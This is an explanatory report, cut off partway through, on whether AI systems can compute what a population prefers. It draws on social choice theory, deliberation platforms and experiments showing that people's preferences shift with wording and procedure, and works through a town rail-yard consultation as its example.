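# Whether preferences exist to be computed: AI systems that report or aggregate what a population wants

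## What it means to treat preferences as quantities that can be computed

Many AI systems now take in what people write, click or vote for and report what those people want as a group. For example, a town council asks its 20,000 residents about three plans for a disused rail yard: a sports hall (plan A), a park (plan B) and housing (plan C). 800 residents write in. A language model sorts their comments and estimates how each writer would rank the plans. A second program adds estimates for the residents who didn't write, combines all the rankings and produces a one-page summary that begins "the town prefers plan B".

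Polis and Remesh host online deliberation among thousands of participants. Platforms like these increasingly use models to predict votes that participants did not cast, according to *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026). *Social Choice with Text* (2026) sets out a research agenda for building text processing into collective decision methods.

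The line about plan B has the form of a measurement, like a statement that a reservoir is 60% full. A reservoir has a level before anyone reads the gauge. For the line about plan B to work the same way, preferences would have to exist as determinate quantities, independent of how anyone asks for them, and some procedure would have to recover and combine them. This report calls this assumption the calculability hypothesis. It combines several claims that people tend to accept or reject together, and separating them requires a few terms.

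### Preference and utility

A person prefers plan B to plan A if she ranks B above A, even if she never gets to choose between them. Her *preference relation* is the collection of all such comparisons over a set of options. For the rail yard, she might prefer B to C, C to A, and B to A.

The relation is *complete* if, for every pair of options, she either ranks one above the other or holds them equally good. A resident who prefers the park to the sports hall, but has no view on how housing compares with either, has an incomplete relation. Having no view is different from holding two plans equal, though a survey form with a single "don't mind" box will record both the same way. The relation is *transitive* if, whenever she ranks B above C and C above A, she also ranks B above A. A resident violates transitivity if she prefers the park to housing for the greenery, housing to the sports hall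 for the rents, and the sports hall to the park because the playground would face her bedroom.

These conditions allow rankings to be turned into numbers. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) does this using a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu. If a preference relation is complete, transitive and continuous, then there is a *utility function*, a rule u that gives every option a number, with u(x) ≤ u(y) exactly when the person ranks y at least as high as x. Continuity means, roughly, that tiny changes in an option never cause sudden jumps in its rank, a condition that three separate plans meet trivially. If the preferences form a cycle, no utility function exists, since u(B) > u(C) > u(A) > u(B) would make u(B) larger than itself. Individual preferences often violate transitivity, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out in discussing proposals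 to build AI on them.

Even where the numbers exist, they contain less information than they seem to. If 3, 2 and 1 represent a resident's ranking of B, C and A, then so do 300, 2 and 1, because any strictly increasing transformation of a valid utility function is also valid. Utility of this kind is *ordinal*, meaning that it records only order, like finishing places in a race. Utility is *cardinal* when the gaps between the numbers are also meaningful, as they are for temperatures, so that one can say that moving from A to C matters twice as much to her as moving from C to B. A ranking alone cannot establish cardinal utility, which requires further evidence, such as which gambles she would accept, and further assumptions about how to interpret that evidence.

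Adding up scores also requires that they be comparable between people. Suppose the council's program scores support out of ten. Two residents have 6 for plan A and 5 for plan B, and a third has 1 for A and 9 for B. The totals are 13 for A and 19 for B, so the three of them "prefer" B. If the third resident's scores are rewritten as 1 and 2, her ranking stays the same, but the totals become 13 and 12, and A wins. Debreu's theorem doesn't determine which set of scores is right. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* points out more generally that the theorem establishes that utility functions exist but doesn't show how to measure them or compare them across people.

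### Five claims

With that vocabulary the calculability hypothesis comes apart into five claims.

1. Each person has a determinate preference before anyone asks.
2. That preference does not depend on how one asks for it.
3. A procedure can recover it from data, including for people whom nobody asked.
4. Individual preferences together fix a collective preference.
5. A system that computes the collective preference may speak for the population.

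Each of them can hold even if the next does not. They are easy to confuse because a system that produces the line about plan B seems to need them all.

Take a resident who has made up her mind for the park before the consultation opens. Claim 1 holds of her. She may still put up her hand for the sports hall at a public meeting where her employer is watching, and mark the park on a secret ballot. It would be natural to say that the ballot gets at her real preference, but open voting has its defenders, since it makes people answer to their neighbours for what they choose, and it is not obvious which of the two is the neutral instrument. The condition that fails here is *procedure invariance*: equivalent ways of asking should give the same preference. (Claim 1 may fail as well, for other residents, and experiments on unstable answers suggest that it often does.)

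Even if everyone's answers stayed the same however the question was asked, the data might not be enough to predict them. Two residents of the same age, on the same street, with the same voting record, can disagree about the park because one of them has a dog that isn't in the data. Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to preferences. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, uses the term "inversion problem" for the fact that what people do can differ from what they prefer. A resident who never visits a park may dislike parks or may live an hour from the nearest one.

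Claim 3 can also be read more weakly, as a claim only about predicting people's answers, and much of the dispute over these systems depends on this reading. A model may correctly predict that a resident would tick "agree" on a particular form, because people like her usually do, even if she has no settled attitude on the question. High accuracy on held-out votes (votes that the model's builders kept back to test it) is therefore good evidence that the model predicts votes, but a separate argument is needed to show that it recovers a preference that already existed. The weaker reading can be true even if claims 1 and 2 are false, which is perhaps why engineers and their critics so often misunderstand each other.

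Perfect knowledge of every individual would still leave the collective preference open. Say the council knows the complete ranking of each of 100 residents:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

If the council counts first choices, the sports hall wins with 40. If it drops the plan with the fewest first choices, the park, and transfers those votes to the voters' second choices, housing beats the sports hall by 60 to 40. If it compares the plans two at a time, the park beats the sports hall by 60 to 40 and housing by 65 to 35. Three reasonable rules therefore produce three different winners from the same rankings. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) adapts to machine learning, shows that no rule for combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind.

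*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* reports experiments showing that models with comparable accuracy in predicting individual votes can differ substantially in how well they preserve the structure of opinion in the group. For example, two models might each get one vote in ten wrong, but one spreads its errors evenly while the other makes them all among the tenants of a single housing estate, whose distinct position then disappears from the results. Predictions about a group are also harder to check than predictions about a person. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) discusses digital twins, which are models built from one person's data to answer or vote as that person would. Researchers can test such a twin by asking that person. A twin of a whole party or town has to combine the views of people who disagree, and no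 single respondent's answers could settle whether it combined them correctly.

Finally, suppose the town has agreed on a rule and the program has applied it correctly. A neighbour who accurately guesses how you would vote does not gain the right to cast your ballot, and the program may likewise have no right to decide for the town. On the deliberative view of democracy, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes in its work on AI and public deliberation, collective decisions get their legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind them, so even a flawless count of preferences could lack legitimacy. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues for keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions altogether.

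The five claims also do not depend on each other so strictly that if one is false, all the later ones must be. Residents might arrive at a town meeting with no view on the rail yard, argue for a weekend and come out wanting the park. Claim 1 was false of them when they arrived, but the meeting's conclusion may still represent them, perhaps more legitimately than a tally of what they would have told a pollster at the door.

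### The will matrix and its companions

The data structure behind most of these systems is a table. Each row stands for a person, each column for a statement or option, and each cell holds that person's support for that statement. Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud, whose paper *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) examines the design choices behind such systems, follow Andrew Konya and colleagues in calling it the *will matrix*. For four residents and three statements it might look like this, with 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement:

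| | The yard needs trees | The town is short of homes | Parking must stay free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | | −1 |
| Ben | | 1 | |
| Chloe | 1 | −1 | |
| Dev | | | 1 |

The technique dates from the late 1970s, when Jean-François Steiner developed *semiometry*. Participants rated how much they liked each of two or three hundred words on a seven-point scale. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then replaced each person's ratings with a position on a few axes that accounted for most of the variation. One axis seemed to run from duty to pleasure. Online shops and film services later applied the same idea to customers and products, and civic platforms applied it to citizens and opinions.

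Half the cells in the table above are blank, and in a real consultation the share is usually far larger, because most people vote on only a few of the statements. How to interpret a blank is a small-scale version of the question the calculability hypothesis raises. If we treat Ben's view on the trees as missing data, it makes sense to estimate it. But if Ben has never thought about the trees, he has no view to estimate, and the resulting number only predicts what he might click.

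The will matrix is one of four working assumptions that Revel and Pénigaud find in the tools they review. The oldest, the *microcosm*, is that a sample can stand for the whole. Ordinary polls need only this assumption. Polis, Remesh and Community Notes (the system on the social network X in which users rate one another's fact-checking notes) add the will matrix and *bridging*, the assumption that statements with support across different groups best represent everyone. More recent systems that use language models to write statements for a group keep the matrix, usually by inferring it. They replace bridging with *synthesis*, the assumption that a model can write a text that represents people who each wrote something different.

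The microcosm is a version of claim 3, since it extends findings to people whom nobody asked. If one reads its blanks as missing data, the matrix involves claims 1 and 2 as well. Bridging and synthesis both answer the question that claim 4 raises, and an example from Revel and Pénigaud shows how much the choice of bridging affects the result. In the example, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. Bridging selects the second because its support in the less favourable group is higher (30% against 10%). If the groups are of equal size, the second statement has 32.5% approval overall and the first has 45%. There may be good reasons to want such a result in a divided country, but they are reasons for choosing a rule, and no amount of data about the voters would supply them. In Revel and Pénigaud's more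 extreme case, each party has 100 members and is solidly united, except that one Democrat and one Republican happen to agree on a couple of issues. Bridging can select those points of agreement as representative of all 200 people.

They object more broadly that most of these tools infer preferences without trying to transform them. They say such "calculability-driven approaches" tend to pick up instinctive reactions, unreflective behaviour or fixed demographic traits. The announcement of a talk by Revel in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* (2025) series states the underlying premise that preferences are "not fixed data points but products of their decision-making contexts". Connor (2026), a linguistic anthropologist's study of how the developers of Polis talk about their platform, reaches a similar conclusion. In her account, the developers recast consensus, which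 people once achieved by talking, as a pattern for a computer to find.

The criticism is strong against anyone who takes the matrix for a picture of what people want, but weaker against a designer who treats it as bookkeeping. Revel and Pénigaud grant that the matrix has an advantage: one can inspect it to find out why a system chose one statement over another. They propose that people reflect in conversation with a language model, which then summarises the results, possibly without any matrix. They concede that this makes the outcome harder to interpret. Their proposal also still depends on the microcosm and on synthesis. They give up the idea that the summary could be correct in the way a measurement is. They regard the collective will as indeterminate, so they would let such summaries inform public debate but not bind anyone.

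Others doubt that better deliberation is the right remedy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that the usual emphasis on deliberation and sortition (choosing participants by lot) focuses on the wrong questions, and that enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour matter more. If that is right, a one-off consultation of 800 letter-writers misses the role of these publics, however reflective the letters are.

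### Gallup's sample and Asimov's voter

People tried to compute what a population wants before AI systems existed. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* counted more than two million postal ballots and forecast that Alf Landon would defeat Franklin Roosevelt. George Gallup used a far smaller sample, built to resemble the electorate, and forecast a Roosevelt victory. Roosevelt won in a landslide. *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), which Gallup wrote with Saul Forbes Rae, presents polling as a way for the public to make itself heard between elections. But in 1936 Gallup was predicting votes, and an election within weeks could check his forecast, as another did in 1948, when he forecast the wrong winner. A poll on what people think of a policy has no comparable check. It also covers only a few questions and can be sensitive to their wording, a limitation for which a Knight First Amendment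 Institute paper on AI mediation cites Gallup himself.

Isaac Asimov's short story "Franchise", published in the magazine *If* in August 1955, describes an American "electronic democracy" in which a computer replaces the election. Asimov named the giant computer Multivac in imitation of the real UNIVAC. Multivac picks a single citizen, Norman Muller, and questions him on topics including the price of eggs. From his answers and a mass of other data, it works out what the result of the election would have been, and that becomes the result. Muller, who had dreaded the day, ends it proud that the nation has voted through him. The story reduces the microcosm to a sample of one. It also removes the check that Gallup had, because with no ballots to count, nobody could discover that Multivac was wrong.

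A version of Multivac for the whole species appears in writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a single powerful system that infers the preferences of all humans, uses them to estimate a *social welfare function* (a rule that ranks outcomes for society as a whole) and then optimises that function. The paper rejects the idea because such a system would probably be less efficient than more pluralistic arrangements, would run against the incentives of every developer with a realistic chance of building it, and would risk concentrating immense power. These objections would apply even if every human preference were perfectly computable, so they do not address claims 1 to 4, which need to be examined separately.

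### From a resident to a public report

The rail yard example shows where each claim is open to doubt. A resident may or may not rank the three plans, and what her ranking them would consist in is a philosophical question. The council's form collects some words or votes from her (claims 1 and 2). A model predicts her votes on the statements she skipped. Her neighbour never wrote in, so a language model prompted with a description of him may answer in his place (claim 3).

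An aggregation rule, a function from many individual preferences to one collective choice or ranking, then combines the rows, and a language model may turn the result into a sentence on the town's behalf (claim 4). The council publishes the sentence. After reading it, some residents move towards or away from what they now take to be the majority view, so a second consultation would find somewhat different preferences. Meanwhile, funding for the rail yard comes up for a vote, and a councillor cites the summary to say that the town has already decided (claim 5).

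## Whether people have a preference before they are asked

A resident filling in the council's form may report a ranking she already holds, as she would her date of birth, or she may work one out as she fills it in. The completed form looks the same either way, so experimenters ask for the same preference in different ways and compare the answers. If claims 1 and 2 are both true, the answers should agree, apart from random slips.

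### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets. One pair was:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1;
- a long shot, with a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

On average the safe bet pays 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 and the long shot pays 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94, so the average payoff gives almost no reason to favour either. Each student picked the bet he would rather play. About an hour later he saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which he would sell a ticket to play each. Someone who ranks the safe bet higher should also ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen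 the safe bet from a pair.

Perhaps the students were just careless. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a small model. Across all pairs, the answers in this experiment fell out as follows:

| | Higher price on the safe bet | Higher price on the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and misreports his preference at rate r when choosing and s when pricing. He chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher with probability p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s). Writing out the other cells similarly and solving for p gives p(1 − p) = 0.295. No probability satisfies this equation, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. Independent errors in reporting a single true ranking therefore can't produce these figures, however high the error rates. Indifference doesn't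 look like the cause either, since students who reversed had rated their preferences as strongly as students who were consistent.

Fourteen other students played for real money on a roulette wheel. To encourage honest pricing, the experimenters used a spin of the wheel to set an offer for each bet. The player sold the bet if the offer was at least as high as his stated price, and otherwise played it. He gained nothing by exaggerating, because his price decided only whether he sold, not how much he received. Six of the fourteen still reversed their preferences every time they could, and five did so sometimes.

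Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview shows how much a person could lose this way. The student had three times preferred a 35/36 chance of 400 points to an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points (with small losses otherwise). He had priced the first bet at 400 points each time and the second at 500, 650 and finally 550. An experimenter could sell him the second bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the first, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could start again. Of the eleven students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about this "money pump". Two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

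According to Lichtenstein and Slovic, people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually too little. On average the students priced the long shots $3.56 above what they were worth and the safe bets a few cents below. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. It is still hard to maintain that choices show the true preference and prices distort it, because in a further experiment with 49 pairs of bets, each method seemed to leave out something that a person with a settled view would presumably care about. The larger prize was 1.3 to 100 times the smaller one, but this ratio had no correlation with which bet people chose. The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

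David Grether and Charles Plott described their experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They considered rival explanations, including weak incentives, indifference, confusion and the possibility that subjects behaved oddly because psychologists were running the study. In their first experiment, people who chose the safe bet reversed 56% of the time without money at stake and 70% of the time with it. Later modelling has cast doubt on whether this means that incentives strengthen the effect, but incentives didn't remove it. Collins and James (2015) review this work and also judge that the phenomenon persisted across Grether and Plott's variations. Gamblers playing with their own money at a Las Vegas casino had already shown the same pattern.

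So claim 2 is false for these bets. Claim 1 could still be true if each person had a hidden ranking that one or both procedures distort, but finding that ranking would require an independent method.

### Two descriptions of the same epidemic

Different methods of asking set slightly different tasks, so it would be more troubling if wording alone changed people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.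 In that group, 78% took the gamble. The two problems offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

The finding has held up well. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* puts the problem's effect at about 0.6 standard deviations and describes a similar result from a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. *Online panels in social science research* reports that 73.7% of workers on the online platform MTurk chose the certain option when the wording was about saving lives, and 59.0% chose the gamble when it was about deaths.

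The two descriptions may not be equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reasonable reader may take it to mean *at least* 200. If so, respondents may have had steady preferences but understood the options differently. Consistent with this, most earlier studies that described both the good and the bad side of each option found no framing effect. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated an experiment that had found an effect even with full descriptions. The earlier comparison included only 97 people. The new study had 1,697 participants in all, and the effect persisted. Ambiguity probably explains a good part of the original result, but not all of it.

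Even the ambiguous version should worry people who design consultations, because official forms rarely spell out both sides. A council could truthfully write either "the park plan keeps 60 of the 100 parking spaces" or "the park plan removes 40 of the 100 parking spaces".

### Answers to political questions

Political scientists had found unstable answers in election surveys some years before anyone priced these bets. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy item, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Their attachment to a party was far more stable. They did not seem to be gradually changing their minds about policy, since on some items their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well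 as they predicted their 1958 answers. For one question, about whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, the data fitted a model in which some respondents had fixed opinions and the others answered as if at random. Converse called answers with no opinion behind them *non-attitudes*.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) offered a less dismissive explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They proposed that most people hold many, often conflicting, considerations about an issue. A question brings a few of these to mind, depending partly on what the person has recently thought about, and the answer is roughly the average of those few.

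Suppose a resident has ten considerations about the rail yard, six favouring the park and four against it, and a random three come to mind when she reads the question. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 40 contain a majority against the park, so she will oppose it one time in three. If a second survey prompts a fresh set, her two answers will differ with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 44%, although her ten considerations have not changed.

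She may never have weighed the ten considerations against each other, so a count of six to four for the park, which treats them all as equally important, does not establish that she truly prefers it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper about training AI systems on human judgments, makes the related concession that where people construct their preferences, variable answers often reflect legitimate considerations that carry different weight in different contexts. Treating all the variation as noise would then discard information about those considerations.

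Choice-blindness experiments test whether people notice when someone else has changed their answers. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked voters in the street before the 2010 Swedish election how they intended to vote and what they thought about twelve issues that divided the left and right coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the original. A participant who had wanted higher petrol taxes might now have to explain why he wanted lower ones. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, usually saying that they had misread the question. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had marked. When the experimenter added up their answers, 92% accepted a total that favoured the other coalition.

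Their voting intentions also moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false result on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 1.7 in a control group of 47. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of the voters were open to changing coalition, far above the 10% or so that polls suggested. The 48% is generous because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and who would have counted as open without seeing the false result. Only 10% switched sides, while 19% went from a definite intention to being undecided.

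A later experiment in Argentina makes the voting result look fragile. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the same trick on 56 people in Buenos Aires before a polarised presidential election. Participants failed to detect 60% of the altered answers that they had to justify, but not one person with a voting intention changed it. In a much larger online version, 5% of the people who saw altered answers changed their intention, against 3.9% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants were also less confident about altered answers even when they let them stand, as though something in them resisted. (The online alterations put answers close to the middle of the scale, where people may feel less sure anyway.)

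People who fail to spot a changed answer may still have had an opinion. They trust a form in their own handwriting, and may defend it out of politeness or to seem consistent. But about half of the Swedes whose vote the false result did not sway gave their ideology or past votes as the reason. They seem to have held a political identity more firmly than the dozen policy positions that supposedly made it up.

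### How the order of thoughts can change an answer

Constructivists think that people often build preferences when asked for them, so they need to explain why a particular question produces a particular answer. *Query theory* is one of the more detailed attempts. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed it in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007) to explain why owners of an object, such as a coffee mug, typically demand at least twice as much to sell it as it seems to be worth to people choosing between it and cash.

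The usual explanation for why owners put a higher price on a mug than choosers do is that giving something up hurts more than getting it pleases. On the query account, the difference comes from memory. Someone deciding what a mug is worth asks herself questions such as "why would I want this?" and "why would I rather have the money?" one at a time, in an order that depends on her situation. An owner begins with reasons to keep the mug, and a chooser begins with reasons to take the cash. The reasons that come to mind first make it harder to recall reasons for the other option. The owner therefore ends up with more reasons to keep the mug and a higher price, even if she and the chooser started with the same memories.

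To test this, researchers ask people to list their thoughts as they occur and then score the order. They subtract the median position of the thoughts in favour of the object from the median position of the thoughts against it, double the result, and divide by the number of thoughts. If someone lists three thoughts in favour and then three against, the medians are 2 and 5, and the score is 2 × (5 − 2)/6 = 1. The reverse order gives −1. Owners score higher than buyers. People might settle on a price first and then list reasons for it, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that the order of thoughts affects the price. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan found better evidence when they eliminated the gap in valuations by making people consider the questions in the other order. They also produced a similar gap among people who did not own the object.

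If the same mechanism operates on policy questions, a form that begins "The town is short of homes" will lead residents to think first of reasons for housing, which will make the reasons for a park harder to recall. Query theory explains less about the two bets, where everything relevant is printed on the page and there is little to remember. Starting from the prize and adjusting too little seems enough to explain that case, so the term "constructed" probably covers several different processes.

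### Whether practice uncovers a stable preference

After failing to remove preference reversal, Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He argued that people have consistent preferences but have to find out what they are, rather than making them up on the spot. On this account, people first respond to an unfamiliar task impulsively and somewhat randomly. With practice, feedback and real incentives, their choices become more considered and consistent, and eventually they also take account of how others are likely to behave. An experiment that asks undergraduates about strange bets for an hour therefore records their behaviour at the first stage.

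There is some evidence for this. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback in markets and in individual choices, and Collins and James credit them with reducing the number of reversals. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals run about equally in both directions, as ordinary mistakes would. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that people recognised the better option in one problem once they could see it. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. 73% chose a pair of options that amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the pair that amounted to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect. When another 86 people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the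 better pair.

But people would also become more consistent with practice if they were learning a preference from the practice itself. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, called this possibility *shaping* and found evidence of it: over repeated auctions, people's bids drifted towards the prices they had just seen. Someone who has no idea what a bet is worth may reasonably use market prices as a guide. Her bids will settle, but they would have settled at a different level if the market's prices had been different.

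Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis gives the council little reason to expect stable preferences from a consultation. It predicts them when people make a choice repeatedly, live with the result each time and adjust. Residents won't get to choose between the sports hall, the park and the housing in that way.

### Whether averaging removes the instability

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, argued that the instability Converse found was largely measurement error. A single survey item is vague, people misread it, and someone with a middling view may choose either side of a crude scale. When they averaged many items about the same broad area, such as government's role in the economy or moral issues, people's positions became steadily more stable as they added items. With enough items, stability approached that of party identification.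 The averaged positions also predicted how people voted much better than single items did.

Suppose each answer is the sum of a fixed attitude and a random error, and that attitudes vary between people with variance V while errors have variance E. The correlation between answers to one item in two surveys is then V/(V + E). If people answer k items that measure the same attitude, and the errors are independent, averaging the answers divides the error variance by k, so the correlation becomes V/(V + E/k). With V = 2 and E = 3, a single item gives a correlation of 0.4, which can make it look as if people hardly have a preference. Averaging ten items gives 2/(2 + 0.3), or about 0.87, for the same people.

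This is a serious objection to anyone who reads low stability as proof that voters have no attitudes, but it may not refute Zaller and Feldman. Their model also implies that averaging many answers would bring the result close to the overall balance of a person's considerations. The two sides might agree on every correlation and differ only about whether to call that balance a preference. Ansolabehere and colleagues also recover a general outlook, rather than a view on a specific choice. The council could know that a resident leans towards public spending without knowing whether she wants homes or a park on this site.

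Averaging also removes only errors that point in different directions. If a form's wording shifts everyone's answers towards housing by an amount b, the average of k answers is the attitude plus b plus a small remainder. Asking more questions with the same wording shrinks the remainder but does not change b.

The same limit applies to the most encouraging evidence about whole populations. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined more than a thousand policy questions that American pollsters had repeated from the 1930s onwards. On more than half, opinion had not changed significantly, and where it had, the changes were mostly modest and made sense in light of events. Public opinion can be this stable even when individuals' answers are not. If 1,000 residents all resemble the one with ten considerations, about 44% will switch sides between two surveys, yet each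 survey will find close to 67% for the park, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. But Page and Shapiro compared questions that kept the same wording. In the disease problem, each wording also produces a large and repeatable majority, and the two majorities are opposite. A stable percentage therefore shows that the public responds consistently to a given question, but only agreement across different questions would show that the percentage measures something independent of them.

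Pooled data can also make people with clear preferences look confused. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses an experiment on snacks in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. If one typical person had made all these choices, the last figure should be the highest, since KitKat and fruit snacks are furthest apart in that person's ranking. But if roughly half the people always prefer chocolate and the rest prefer fruit, and most chocolate lovers like KitKat best, each person can be consistent. Differences between people explained the irregularities well in both data sets Si tested. This is a good reason to distrust claims that individuals are confused when those claims rest on group percentages. But differences between people can't explain the reversals among Lichtenstein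 and Slovic's students, because there the same person gave both conflicting answers.

### The rational agent inside

Much of behavioural economics accepts the experimental findings but tries to preserve the idea that people have underlying preferences. On this view, a person's choices reflect both what she really wants and the effects of bias, inattention or poor reasoning. If an analyst can identify the errors and remove their effects, what remains is her true preference, which policy can then serve. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) call this approach *preference purification* and argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

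They object that nobody has shown that the inner agent exists. Purification assumes that a person who reasoned without mistakes would arrive at consistent preferences that did not depend on context. Correct reasoning may not produce such preferences. Suppose a resident leans towards whichever plan the form describes first, the park or the housing. She has read every word, believes nothing false about either plan and has made no logical mistake, so the analyst has no error to remove. Telling her to disregard the order is sound advice, but it leaves her without an answer, because the order had decided which plan she favoured.

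Sometimes there clearly is an error. The people who chose the worse pair of gambles in Tversky and Kahneman's problem wanted more money but hadn't added the gambles together, so an analyst can correct them by a standard they accept. The epidemic problem is less clear. An analyst can tell people that their two answers conflict, but the arithmetic doesn't determine whether they ought to be cautious or to gamble with 600 lives.

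A defender of purification can reply that it needs no inner agent, only a sensible estimate of what someone would choose if she were well informed and thinking carefully. That seems fair for many purposes. But the estimate depends on which conditions count as good for thinking, and when different good conditions lead to different choices, the analyst has to choose among them. The result may then be a reasonable basis for policy, but it is no longer a measurement of a preference the person already had.

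### Where policy questions tend to fall

The evidence for claims 1 and 2 is strongest for preferences that people have actually used. Someone who buys a snack every day has tried the alternatives, compares them on few dimensions and soon finds out if she chose badly. Broad political loyalties also look stable, presumably because people keep returning to them. The casino gamblers showed that familiarity with a subject isn't always enough, so people may need practice at the particular kind of judgment the question requires. People most clearly construct their preferences when the question is new, when it involves weighing several unlike things against each other, and when they have rarely thought about it.

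Most specific policy questions are of the second kind, though many people have firm views on moral issues and on questions closely identified with their party. A resident may also have held the same attitudes towards green space, rents and traffic for years. But she probably hasn't decided how much of one she would give up for another on a disused rail yard, and she would need to do that to rank the three plans.

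Questions about how AI systems should behave are newer still. In PRISM, a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries, participants described in their own words the principles that a language model should follow. Their answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the survey of about twenty questions in 13 minutes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) therefore treats these answers as "top of mind" preferences, which recent media coverage could influence. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what PRISM participants said they valued with what they rewarded in a model's responses. It found stable differences in how much weight people gave to features of a response, but estimates for any one person from a short history did not reproduce well. The work of Ansolabehere and colleagues suggests roughly this result when estimates rest on a few noisy answers.

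The council could cheaply test whether the design of its form affects the result of this consultation. It could print two versions, with the plans in a different order and the same facts in different words, and send each to a random half of the town. If the park wins comfortably on both, the order and wording hardly matter for this decision, whether or not residents had a preference before they were asked. If the park wins on one and housing on the other, collecting more forms of either kind won't settle which the town prefers.

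## Philosophical arguments about what a preference is

If the park wins on one version of the council's form and housing wins on the other, a councillor may still ask which plan the residents really prefer. Whether her question has an answer depends on what a preference is. Mentalists hold that it is a state of mind that helps to cause a person's choices. Behaviourists hold that it is only a pattern in those choices. Interpretivists hold that it is whatever makes the best sense of the person as a whole. The council's program has something to compute under each account, but what it computes differs between them.

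### A state of mind behind the choice

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that reflects everything the person considers relevant. Choices are evidence for such a ranking, but they also depend on beliefs. A resident may tick "housing" on a council survey because she thinks the flats will go to local families. If the council means to sell them to investors, her answer doesn't show that she prefers the actual plan. Inferring her preference from her choice requires knowing what she believed, so the choice and the preference can't be the same thing.

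Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend a similar view by appealing to ordinary scientific practice. Scientists accept that something exists when their best theories can't do without it, which is why physicists believe in electrons. Economists' best theories of decision all contain a relation that plays the role of a preference by motivating people to act. Unless economists doubt those theories, they should provisionally treat preferences as real. Hausman thinks the comparison with electrons makes preferences sound too exotic, because he regards them as part of common-sense reality, like tables and chairs.

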